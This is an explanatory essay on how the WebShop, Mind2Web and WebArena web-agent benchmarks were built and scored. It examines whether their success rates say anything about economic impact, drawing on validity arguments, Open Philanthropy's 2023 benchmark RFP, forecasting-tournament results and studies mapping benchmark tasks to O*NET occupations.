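# What WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena scores say about economic impact

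## How the three benchmarks work

Research groups at three American universities published WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena in 2022 and 2023 to test web agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal on websites. A user might ask such an agent to find a pair of shoes under a certain price or look up the cost of sending a parcel. The agents in all three studies run on language models, programs that learn from large quantities of text. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a page, then outputs the next action, such as clicking, typing or selecting something. This repeats with each new page until the agent ends the task.

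A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an environment to do them in and a rule for scoring them. Because the tasks and scoring rule are the same for every agent, researchers can compare agents with one another. The main score is usually the success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes in full. An agent that completes 40 of 100 tasks has a success rate of 40%, even if it nearly completed the other 60.

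People do much of their shopping, booking and record-keeping on websites, some of it for pay, so a rising success rate on these benchmarks could be a sign of economic impact. Whether it is depends first on what an agent had to do to get the score.

### WebShop

WebShop is a single simulated shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) stocked it with 1,181,436 products scraped from amazon.com, in fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. The products keep their real titles, descriptions, prices and options, such as size and colour. The site is much plainer than Amazon, with only four types of page: a search page, a list of results, a product page and a page of further product details. The researchers also supplied their own search engine, which gives every agent the same results for the same query.

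WebShop's tasks came from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker saw one product from the catalogue and wrote an instruction that would lead an automatic shopping agent to it, without copying the whole title. The researchers collected 12,087 instructions, averaging about 16 words, and set aside 500 for testing. One worker asked for black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars that are "good in rain weather" and have "puffy soles". Another wanted easy-to-install "white blackout shades that are 66 inches in width and 66 inches in height". A third asked for a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 inches square, in the colour "gingko light".

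In WebShop, the agent reads a stripped-down text version of each page and has two kinds of action, search and choose. On the search page it can type a query. On every other page it can only choose a button: a product, an option, the next page of results, a way back, or "Buy". Choosing "Buy" ends the attempt. The agent doesn't log in or enter payment or delivery details.

Yao and colleagues show two attempts to buy the blackout shades. A human worker searched with the measurements written in words, opened a product and went back. The worker then tried the shorter query "66 x 66 blackout shades", since product listings tend to abbreviate. The worker opened a different product, chose the right size and a white version, and bought it, earning full marks in eight actions. The researchers' agent searched once, for a width of 65 inches, then opened a product and bought it without setting any options.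 It scored 0.2 out of 1 in three actions.

A program scores each purchase by checking its product type, attributes, options and price against the instruction. A purchase that meets every requirement is a success, even if it is not the product the worker was looking at. One that meets only some of them earns partial credit between zero and one. The attributes are short phrases, such as "waterproof", that the researchers attached to the products and hid from the agent. An agent shopping for the sneakers must therefore infer from the listing whether a shoe is suitable for rain.

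### Mind2Web

WebShop covers one kind of task on one website. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is broader, with 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites that are popular in the United States. The websites span 31 domains within travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information.

Crowd workers again wrote the tasks, this time starting from ideas suggested by ChatGPT. They then carried out the tasks in a browser that recorded each action along with a snapshot of the page at that moment, including its code, layout and network traffic. The researchers reviewed the recordings, cut stray steps and threw out 61 of the 2,411 tasks. The remaining tasks take 7.3 actions on average. The pages are harder to read than WebShop's because each has more than 1,100 elements (links, buttons, text boxes and so on), compared with 38 in WebShop.

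*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a later study of web agents, reprints several of the tasks. One is to work out a FedEx Ground rate "for a 3-pound package from zip code 10019 to zip code 90028". Another, at the department store Macy's, is "Search for boys' infant pajamas below $40." The dataset also includes food errands, one of which begins "Check for pickup restaurant available in Boston, NY [sic]" and specifies 5 pm on March 18, for one guest.

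Mind2Web tests agents on stored web pages, so the agent never operates a website. At each step, the agent receives the task, one page and a list of the actions so far, and has to predict the next action in a recorded human sequence. It must identify which element the human used and whether they clicked it, typed into it or selected an option from it. The earlier actions are always the human's, so a wrong answer at one step doesn't affect the next. This design makes the test easy to run and repeat, but the agent never has to notice that something has gone wrong and recover.

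In the restaurant task, the first page includes a button for booking a reservation and a drop-down menu with the option "Dine in". The correct prediction for this step is to choose the menu and select "Pickup". The code of a whole page is often too long to give to a large language model, so Deng and colleagues first had a smaller model pick out the most likely elements. The large model then chose among them in a multiple-choice format that always included "None of the above". *AgentBench* (2023), a broader collection of agent tests that includes Mind2Web tasks, presents the same restaurant question in the same format.

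When a step would have had real consequences, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment, the crowd worker marked it as a fake click, which the software recorded as an ordinary click but did not carry out. An agent can therefore get full marks for a booking task even though neither the worker nor the agent made a booking.

A step is correct if both the element and the operation match the recording, with some allowance for elements that do the same thing. A task is a success only if every step is correct, so an agent that proposes a different but workable route to the FedEx rate fails the task.

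### WebArena

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued in *WebArena* that simulated sites such as WebShop oversimplified the web and that stored pages confined an agent to the states someone had recorded. They therefore built a set of working websites that any research group can run on its own machines.

WebArena has four main sites. The first is a shop with about 90,000 products, some of them from WebShop's data. The second is a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, with 127,390 posts. The third holds 300 projects on a copy of GitLab, a service where programmers store code and work on it together. The fourth is a store-management system, where the owner of an online shop edits products and looks up customers and orders. WebArena also includes a map of the northeastern United States, a calculator, a notepad, an offline copy of the English Wikipedia and the user manuals for some of the software.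 An agent can really delete a review or place an order, because the researchers can restore every site to its starting state afterwards.

In WebArena, the agent starts logged in as a particular user. On the shopping site, the user is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, and in the store-management system, the user is the owner, with full access. Tasks can therefore refer to "my last order" or "my projects", and the agent can look up the answer in the user's history on the site. Zhou and colleagues knew of no earlier public test environment for agents that gave its users distinct roles and histories.

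WebArena uses tasks written by its own research team. The team started with 241 templates, which are sentences with one or two blanks, and filled the blanks in different ways to get 812 tasks, an average of 3.3 per template. Tasks from the same template can still differ a lot in the effort they take. For example, "Fork metaseq" asks the agent to make its own copy of one software project on GitLab, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires repeating that for each of Facebook's projects.

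Many WebArena tasks are questions, such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo". *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024), a later study that used WebArena, lists others, including "Tell me the total cost of my latest pending order?" Some tasks require the agent to reach a certain page, such as the GitLab code changes awaiting the user's review. The rest require it to change something on a site, such as "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke". The WebArena paper's main example spans three sites. The agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file on GitLab.

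The agent sees the address, the open tabs and the contents of the current page, much as a person does in a browser. The contents can come as code, a screenshot, or an outline that leaves out most of the code. The agent can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, open and switch tabs, and go straight to an address. Each element on the page has a number, so to press "Add to Cart" the agent gives the click command and that button's number. In the first experiments, an agent had at most 30 steps.

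WebArena counts a task as successful if the agent reaches the right outcome, whatever steps it takes. If the task is a question, the scoring program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Some questions require an exact match, while others only require the answer to contain certain words. When the wording could vary, as with "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes" for the length of a walk, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the task is to change something on a site, the program inspects the state of the site. For example, when the agent is told to ask the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the right section and contains the right words.

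A few tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for the shop's telephone number, which the site does not give, so the only correct response is that the task cannot be done.

### The first published scores

On WebShop, the best agent of 2022 succeeded on 29% of tasks, compared with 59% for human experts. It had learned to imitate about 1,000 recorded human shopping sessions. Part of its score required little skill, since pasting the instruction into the search box and buying the first result succeeded 9.6% of the time.

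The "experts" who scored 59% were the best seven of 13 crowd workers whom the researchers had recruited and trained. The average worker scored 50%. Yao and colleagues remark that the task takes patience and consistency, which some of the workers lacked. The 59% is therefore what careful, lightly trained people achieved under this scoring rule, not the limit of human ability at shopping.

WebShop also tested its agents on the real Amazon and eBay, using 100 of the test instructions and scoring the purchases by hand. The agent that imitated people succeeded on 27% of the instructions at Amazon and 21% at eBay, compared with 65% and 40% for people. The sample is small, but the Amazon result is close enough to the simulated one to suggest that the agent had learned something about searching a shop, not just the quirks of the simulated site.

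Mind2Web's first results depend heavily on whether one counts steps or whole tasks. The agent with the highest step accuracy got 52.0% of steps right on websites seen in training, but completed 5.2% of the tasks there. No agent in the study completed more than 7.1% of tasks in any test setting, because a single wrong step fails the task and most runs contained at least one. GPT-4, which the researchers tested on only 50 tasks per setting to save money, completed 2.0%. There is no human score for comparison because the human recordings are the answer key.

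In WebArena's first published results, the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The people were five computer science students, who attempted one task from each of 170 templates. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the students' attempts and found that half of the failures came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or the job incomplete, such as giving only a name when the task required a name and an email address.

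GPT-4's success rate on WebArena depended partly on one sentence in its instructions, which told it to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With that sentence included, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done, and its success rate was 11.70%. Removing the sentence raised the rate to 14.41%. A published score therefore reflects both the model and its instructions, and changing the instructions alone can move the score by a few points.

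The three success rates also measure different things. WebShop's 29% is the share of purchases that matched a description. Mind2Web's 7.1% is the share of recordings in which an agent reproduced every step correctly, with the human's earlier steps supplied each time. WebArena's 14.41% is the share of tasks in which an agent gave a correct answer or made the correct change to a working site. These figures do not show that the agents of 2023 were worse than those of 2022, or that shopping is twice as easy as managing a store.

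### What the authors built them for

All three papers were written for researchers who needed somewhere to train and test better agents. None of them presents its success rate as a measure of output, productivity, wages or employment.

The WebShop paper presents the benchmark as a testbed for research on language and decision-making. It was meant to help with technical problems: writing good search queries, exploring a site sensibly, understanding messy product text, and remembering earlier products well enough to go back to them. The paper also mentions a practical use, sparing people tedious chores such as buying products and booking appointments, but it doesn't estimate how much effort an agent with a given score would save.

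Deng and colleagues created Mind2Web to help develop a generalist agent that can follow instructions on any website, including sites it has not seen before. They thought such an agent could help people with disabilities and people who find modern websites confusing. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State laboratory behind the dataset, repeats this on the page where it distributes the data, and says the data is released "solely for research purposes". The paper lists professionals in software development, research and law among the groups whose tasks a future version might add.

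Of the three papers, WebArena comes closest to making an economic claim. It opens by suggesting that agents able to do everyday tasks on request could "augment human capabilities, improve efficiency, and increase accessibility". This is a hope for agents that work well. The benchmark has the more modest purpose of giving researchers a realistic and repeatable way to measure agents' progress on tasks people routinely do online.

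## What a score must show to be evidence about the economy

A WebArena score is the share of 812 tasks on a few copied websites that an agent completes. Economic impact is a change in output, productivity, wages or employment that follows from people using AI systems. Concluding from a score of 80% that online shops will soon need fewer office staff would take six steps, and any of them can fail even when the earlier ones hold.

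| Step | How it can fail | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate | The scoring program accepts wrong answers | Whether the reported score is accurate |
| The score reflects ability on tasks of this kind | Partial credit goes up although the agent completes no more tasks | What a partial-credit score means |
| The ability extends to the tasks of jobs | The shop's real tasks are of a different kind, or take hours | Whether the tasks resemble paid work, and how hard they are |
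| The job tasks add up to a job | The agent can look up orders but can't deal with an angry supplier | How much of the work the tasks cover, and how an agent's finished work compares with a professional's |
| Firms adopt the system | Checking the agent's work costs more than the agent saves | How many firms use agents, and for what |
| Output or employment changes | Staff save time, but the shop sells no more and keeps everyone on | Data on productivity and employment |

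*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an agent that scores 82% on a benchmark hasn't necessarily shown 82% of the ability the designers wanted to test. WebArena is one of its examples. A language model grades some of WebArena's answers, and nobody has published a comparison of its grades with human graders'.

The step from job tasks to jobs is also hard, because benchmarks cover the labour market unevenly. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks focused heavily on programming, while most employment and economic value were in other kinds of work. An agent could therefore do well on all of those tasks without affecting most jobs.

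The uncertainty also compounds across the steps. If each step had, for illustration, an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8 to the power of six, or about 26%. This is the probability that the whole argument holds, not the probability of economic impact, which can also come about in other ways, such as through AI tools that help people work faster without operating a website.

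*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws a similar lesson from validity theory, the study of what conclusions a test score can support. The more abstract and complex the conclusion, the more conditions have to hold and the more evidence they need. Little more than honest scoring is needed to conclude that an agent completes 80% of WebArena's tasks, but concluding that shops will need fewer staff also requires every other condition in the chain to hold.

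### How far a score should move a belief

Few readers can settle all six steps, but they can still ask how much a score should change their minds. That depends on how probable the score would be if agents were close to doing paid work, compared with how probable it would be if they were not. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. If the score is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence at all, however impressive it looks. The rule for using the ratio is:

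odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

All the numbers in this example are invented. The claim is that within two years agents will be able to do half the office work of a typical online shop, as well and as cheaply as the staff. A reader initially thinks this is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The reader then sees an announcement that an agent has completed 80% of WebArena's tasks.

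If the claim is true, the reader thinks a score that high is 95% likely, since office work includes many errands like WebArena's. The reader thinks it is 60% likely even if the claim is false, because an agent might master short errands and still be very bad at longer work. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the odds that the claim is true from 0.25 to about 0.40, and the probability from 20% to 28%.

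If the chance of seeing the same score when the claim is false were 10%, the ratio would be 9.5 and the reader would end up 70% confident in the claim. So the argument over these benchmarks is largely about how likely an agent that is far from ready for paid work is to score well on them. Nobody has measured that probability directly, so people estimate it from what the tasks require.

### The 2023 request for proposals

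In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to apply for grants of $0.3 million to $3 million to build better benchmarks for agents. It argued that agents could easily score well without being close to doing consequential work. It wanted tests to help people judge whether and when agents could replace or outperform workers in professions that make up a large share of the labour market. It was just as interested in whether agents could cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up research.

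Open Philanthropy named WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena among the benchmarks that mostly tested simple jobs such as finding information on the web. It accepted that the tasks were realistic, but objected that even if the next generation of agents did them perfectly, it would not necessarily be obvious how close those agents were to more consequential work. A perfect score would be quite probable whether or not they were close.

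This judgement was based on reading the tasks, without data on how scores had related to economic outcomes. Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024) reached a similar view in *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*. They criticised benchmarks with tasks such as ordering a pizza to an address, which they did not consider economically valuable work, and instead tested agents on eight tasks from finance and consulting.

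The request closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants. One of these grants, described in Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for web-based tasks*, supported TheAgentCompany, a benchmark based on office jobs.

### Construct validity

Open Philanthropy asked for three properties above all, which it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

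Construct validity is how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, and Open Philanthropy explained it with the interview question "How satisfied are you with your life?" An unhappy person might give a cheerful answer because it is socially expected, and that answer would be a poor measure of their well-being.

A benchmark's validity depends on what it is used to measure. WebShop may be a good measure of whether an agent can find a product that matches a description. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure how much impact agents would have on the real world in the near future, so it preferred tasks from real professions, in settings as close as possible to the real ones. It would consider games and other artificial settings only with a strong argument for their validity. It expected sceptics and enthusiasts to draw very different conclusions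 from the same game score, which means they would disagree about the likelihood ratio.

The slides for Open Philanthropy's webinar about the request, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, are more favorable to WebShop than the request is. (An RFP is a request for proposals, and an LLM is a large language model.) The slides use WebShop as an example of construct validity because it "measures sim-to-real transfer", which probably refers to Yao and colleagues' experiment on the real Amazon and eBay. They don't mention Mind2Web or WebArena by name. The slides and the request don't really conflict, because the experiment showed that the agent's shopping ability partly carried over to real shops, but not that it carried over to anyone's job.

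*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

Even benchmarks designed around professional work are hard to validate. Zhu examined a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of which stood in for paid or multi-step work, to see whether those four measured anything that the academic tests missed. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations (models with particular settings, such as how long they reason before answering) that had a score on every benchmark. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models that did well on academic tests mostly did well on the economic ones too.

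Zhu then looked for a separate "economic" ability in the pattern of scores and found none. Zhu also hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, first using a single figure for each model's general ability and then using three. With the prediction methods that worked best, three figures predicted both the economic and the academic scores slightly better than one did. Another family of methods gave the opposite result. These results are some evidence that models have more than one kind of ability, but little evidence that the economic benchmarks measure a separate one. Zhu did not compare any of the scores with real economic outcomes.

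Two benchmarks can also agree because they share a format rather than because they test the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found cases where benchmarks with a similar format agreed more closely than benchmarks that were supposed to test the same ability. Agents that do well on WebArena may also do well on another web benchmark because they are good at clicking through websites in a test, which is not much evidence that they can do office work.

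### Consequential tasks and a continuous scale

Open Philanthropy also wanted a benchmark's hardest tasks to be important enough that, ideally, a wide range of researchers would agree that an agent able to do them would have a massive economic effect or pose massive risks. Its most extreme example was the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. A more practical standard was a task that would take an expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. By contrast, the WebArena tasks it quoted were to find the cafe closest to a university library and to "Cancel order 3021".

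The continuous scale was meant to give warning of rapid gains. Language models had jumped from under 10% to over 50% on several benchmarks in a short time, and a score that stays near zero until it shoots up is not much use for forecasting. Open Philanthropy was unsure how to prevent this, but suggested including tasks at many levels of difficulty, from changing one feature of a small program to restructuring a large one, so that agents would pass them gradually. It also suggested partial credit, based for example on experts' ratings of how close the agent came, or on how often a person had to step in when the agent got stuck. It is still unclear how much half a point is worth economically, because a half-finished tax return may save an accountant an hour or may have to be redone from the start.

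To get the three Cs, Open Philanthropy was willing to accept a less convenient benchmark. A single task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars to run, and people could grade the results using their own judgement. The same agent could get different results on different days, for example because it had to deal with real people. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough.

These are roughly the features that WebArena's designers worked hardest to provide. They make WebArena good for comparing agents, but they don't make its score any more relevant to jobs. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it was supposed to measure.

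A benchmark of 20 long projects may be much closer to paid work than WebArena is, but still too small to show whether this year's agent is better than last year's. If an agent completes half of 20 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. WebArena has 812 tasks, which would reduce the margin to between three and four points if the tasks were independent. Many of them share a template, so the actual margin is somewhat wider.

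### Forecasters who agreed about benchmarks

Open Philanthropy had some evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) that benchmark scores were not resolving disagreements about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with cash prizes for doing it well. According to Open Philanthropy, the participants broadly agreed about how fast benchmark scores would rise but continued to disagree about what AI would do to the world.

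According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, XPT participants agreed much more about near-term developments in AI than about its risks. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The full report, as quoted by a reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the people most and least worried about AI. But AI experts tended to expect some benchmark results sooner than the other participants did, and they thought very rapid economic growth more likely.

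The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looked at forecasts of AI progress on three benchmarks and a mathematics contest. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and they had disagreed more than Open Philanthropy's summary suggests. But across all the questions with known answers, people who made better short-range forecasts were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others.

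Open Philanthropy's explanation for why people can agree on scores and disagree on consequences was that the benchmarks were too far removed from anything important. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, attributed more of the disagreement to the forecasters. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues thought this was consistent with people looking for evidence that confirmed their views once there was little risk of being proved wrong. If that is right, better benchmarks will change fewer minds than Open Philanthropy hoped.

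In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. Open Philanthropy had cited this project as early evidence that harder and more realistic benchmarks could change people's minds, but the answer to one of the best short-term questions would have closed only about one percentage point of a gap of about 20.

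All this concerns catastrophe more than the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which Open Philanthropy funded, addresses the economy more directly. It asked economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. The experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

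In the slow scenario, AI can top up an online grocery cart. In the rapid one, it outperforms all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, so it could presumably do that too. We should therefore expect an agent that shops reliably in all three scenarios, and seeing one would help a forecaster very little in judging which scenario is coming.

### Whether low scores tell us more than high ones

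Open Philanthropy listed projects similar to Mind2Web and WebArena as eligible for its grants because they set an agent to work in an environment and measured the result. It added that some eligible projects would be stronger candidates than others.

A better argument for the benchmarks is that failure on easy tasks should be good evidence that an agent isn't ready for paid work, even though success on them is poor evidence that it is. For example, an agent that can't find an order in a store's records is unlikely to be able to run the store.

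The invented numbers from earlier bear this out. If the claim about office work is true, the chance that the agent scores below 80% is only 5%. If the claim is false, the chance is 40%. A score below 80% is then eight times as probable if the claim is false, and it cuts the reader's belief from 20% to 3%. A high score raised it only to 28%. For a benchmark of long paid projects, suppose that the chance of a high score is 50% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. Now the high score is the more informative result:

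| Benchmark (invented numbers) | Belief before | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short web errands | 20% | 28% | 3% |
| Long paid projects | 20% | 71% | 12% |

A low score is evidence that agents can't do jobs only if a capable worker would score well. On WebShop, trained crowd workers averaged only 50%, and they were being paid for the work. An agent that scores 50% has matched them, so its score doesn't show that agents can't do jobs. Mind2Web has a similar problem, because an agent can fail a task by taking a sensible route that differs from the recorded one. WebArena is the best of the three for this purpose, because people completed 78% of its tasks.

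A low score also goes out of date. GPT-4's 14% on WebArena in 2023 was good evidence of what agents could do that year, but much weaker evidence of what they would do three years later, because scores on other benchmarks had risen so fast.

Finally, a low score for web agents is evidence only against economic impact that depends on web agents. Open Philanthropy's companion request for research on the real-world effects of language models cites two early studies of AI at work. In mid-2022, GitHub found that programmers using its Copilot tool finished a set task in about one hour instead of two. In September 2023, researchers at Harvard Business School and elsewhere reported that consultants using GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better but did some worse. The best agents in the original WebShop (2022) and WebArena (2023) papers completed only 29% and 14% of the tasks. AI was already useful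 at work despite those low scores, because the programmers and consultants used it as an assistant and did the rest of the job themselves.

Coefficient Giving returned to the subject in 2025 with *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, which asks for tests of dangerous abilities that could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks. It suggests that such tests will probably need tasks that challenge world-class experts and last for days. It also calls for low scores to correspond to poor real-world performance, so harder tasks alone are not enough. An agent might fail a project lasting several days and still be able to do many of the shorter tasks that people are paid for.

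## Checking whether the tasks resemble paid work

WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena don't base their tasks on anyone's job, but some of the tasks may still be work that employers pay people to do. To find out, a reader has to look at how the researchers chose the tasks and compare them with a description of what workers do each day.

### Where the tasks came from

Zhou and colleagues chose the types of website in WebArena based on their own browser histories. Each of them summarised what they had been trying to do in particular stretches of their history, which gave about 200 examples. They then sorted the sites they had visited into types, picked the four most prominent and built one site of each type.

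The team then wrote the tasks, with some inspiration from ChatGPT. The team's guidelines asked for creative tasks. They treated opening an account as too obvious and suggested adding a constraint, as in "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one". This makes the test more varied, but it favours unusual requests, and a lot of paid work is routine.

For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues used traffic rankings to choose three to five popular sites in each of 31 consumer-oriented domains. ChatGPT wrote 50 sample tasks per site, intended to cover the site's different functions. Each crowd worker saw ten of these samples before proposing new tasks, and the researchers rejected proposals that were too similar to the samples. A rarely used function could therefore inspire a task as easily as a heavily used one.

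WebShop's crowd workers earned 15 cents for each catalogue product they described, and had to mention at least one of its attributes and one buying option. One product on the form was a spatula for applying hair-removal cream. The workers didn't have to want the products, and Yao and colleagues describe no step that favoured products people often buy.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), who introduced the office benchmark TheAgentCompany in *The Agent Company*, object to this way of choosing tasks. They argue that researchers who take tasks from their own browsing don't consider how important or time-consuming the tasks are, which biases the selection towards what matters to academics in computer science. They name WebArena as one example. This is partly self-criticism, because WebArena's two lead authors, Shuyan Zhou and Frank Xu, also worked on TheAgentCompany.

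The bias is easy to see in WebArena's sites. A service for managing code would probably not have been among the top four in the browser histories of nurses or lorry drivers. Mind2Web and WebShop took their tasks from crowd workers, but their success rates, like WebArena's, don't reflect how important each task is. Every task has the same weight, so an odd request invented for the test counts as much as one that office staff handle forty times a day.

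### Matching the tasks to occupations

Tasks can resemble paid work even when their origin makes that seem unlikely. The usual reference for checking this is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists each occupation's tasks, rated by importance and frequency, and the more general activities and abilities the job requires.

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had helped write WebArena, used O\*NET to classify work by domain and by skill. The domain classification has 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which divide into occupations and then into specific tasks. The skill classification has 41 activities that occur across many jobs, such as "getting information", grouped into information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others.

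The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 model each benchmark task's instruction and the two classifications, and asked it to pick every job family and skill that applied. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks instead of processing all 72,342 tasks. They drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added few new categories. This left 10,288 tasks, including 300 from each of the three web benchmarks.

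The number of tasks the sampling procedure needs before it stops shows how varied a benchmark is. Wang and colleagues shuffled each sample and repeated the procedure 500 times. On average, it stopped after about 273 tasks for WebArena, 182 for Mind2Web and only 14 for WebShop. WebShop's 12,087 instructions are nearly identical in the kinds of work they involve.

The researchers then calculated each benchmark's coverage, which is the share of categories that at least one of its tasks matches:

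coverage = categories with at least one matching task ÷ all categories

| Benchmark | Domain coverage | Job families (of 23) | Skill coverage | Activities (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 8.7% | 2 | 12.2% | 5 |
| Mind2Web | 30.4% | 7 | 31.7% | 13 |
| WebArena | 39.1% | 9 | 43.9% | 18 |
| TheAgentCompany | 30.4% | 7 | 56.1% | 23 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 56.5% | 13 | 85.4% | 35 |

Wang and colleagues published the percentages, and the whole numbers can be calculated from them. Mind2Web's figures may be slightly low, because they sampled from 1,015 of its 2,350 tasks.

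People checked some of the model's matches, but the paper gives two accounts of how. In the main text, two annotators checked 90 examples, and their agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In an appendix, three graduate students checked 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. In both accounts, the checkers disagreed with about one match in ten. The students saw the model's answer before judging it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen the categories themselves. Most of the disagreements were over vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing.

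An error rate of one in ten can distort coverage, even though it would have little effect on an average. In a sample of 300 tasks, it means about 30 faulty matches. Some leave out a category that belongs, which matters little if another task also matches it. Others add a category that doesn't belong, and one of these is enough to mark a whole job family as covered. Each job family adds 4.3 percentage points to domain coverage, so two families counted by mistake would account for nearly nine of WebArena's 39.1 points.

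### Why coverage flatters a benchmark

Even if every match were correct, domain coverage would overstate how much paid work a benchmark represents, because a single task is enough to cover a whole job family. A benchmark with only 23 tasks, one for each job family, would have a coverage of 100%, while one with 1,000 tasks that reproduced everything an accountant does could have a coverage of 4.3%, since accountants belong to a single family.

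SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs that clients paid for, yet its published coverage is the same as WebShop's, at 8.7% for domains and 12.2% for skills. Coverage measures how many kinds of work a benchmark includes, so a job that a client paid for counts the same as an instruction to buy a pillow cover that no real customer wanted.

WebArena's domain coverage is also higher than TheAgentCompany's, although Xu and colleagues consulted O\*NET when they wrote their tasks and Zhou and colleagues started from browser histories. TheAgentCompany's tasks all take place in one software company, which limits the number of job families they can match, while WebArena's tasks cover shopping, maps, forums and code. TheAgentCompany has higher skill coverage, with 23 activities to WebArena's 18, partly because its agents have to get information from simulated colleagues.

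In their comparison of benchmarks, Xu and colleagues marked the tasks in WebArena and Mind2Web as having no association with real-world occupations. Wang and colleagues, however, linked WebArena to nine job families and Mind2Web to seven. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the two groups meant different things. Xu and colleagues seem to have asked whether the designers built the tasks around occupations, while Wang and colleagues asked whether any occupation includes similar tasks.

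It is much easier to answer yes to the second question. Mind2Web's request for a FedEx Ground rate is an errand if someone is mailing a birthday present, but paid work if a shipping clerk is preparing an invoice. The instruction is the same in both cases, and the language model had no other information.

Wang and colleagues distinguish relevance from representativeness. A task is relevant to work if it matches some domain or skill. It is representative only if it also has the scope, context and complexity of the actual work. On their project website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, they warn that some benchmark tasks look like real work but need little knowledge of the field or only a few skills.

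To partly test whether the tasks were representative, Wang and colleagues counted the skills and job families that each task matched. Across all the benchmarks, 27.0% of tasks needed only one skill, while 32.6% needed four or more. Most tasks (77.1%) matched more than one job family, but only 8.5% matched more than three.

The number of skills is a reasonable sign of how complicated a task is. The number of job families is harder to interpret. A task may match several because it combines, say, legal and financial knowledge, or because it is so generic that anyone in an office might do it. For example, looking up a customer's email address is relevant to sales, administration and management, but it isn't representative of the work in any of them.

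### Weighting by employment and pay

Coverage also treats all job families as equally important, though some employ far more people than others. To account for this, Wang and colleagues separately counted the tasks in each family and compared the counts with the family's share of employment and of total pay (the number of workers multiplied by the median salary), using official figures for 2024. The analysis pools all 43 benchmarks, so it describes the field as a whole rather than WebArena or Mind2Web in particular.

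The programming tasks that dominate the benchmarks belong mainly to the computer and mathematical family, which has 7.6% of US employment. The researchers also had a language model label each O\*NET task as digital or physical, and found that many of the neglected families included work that agents could help with. In management, 88% of the work was digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples matched it. In legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to state and that a program can check. A program can check whether an agent has deleted a review much more easily than whether it has negotiated a good contract.

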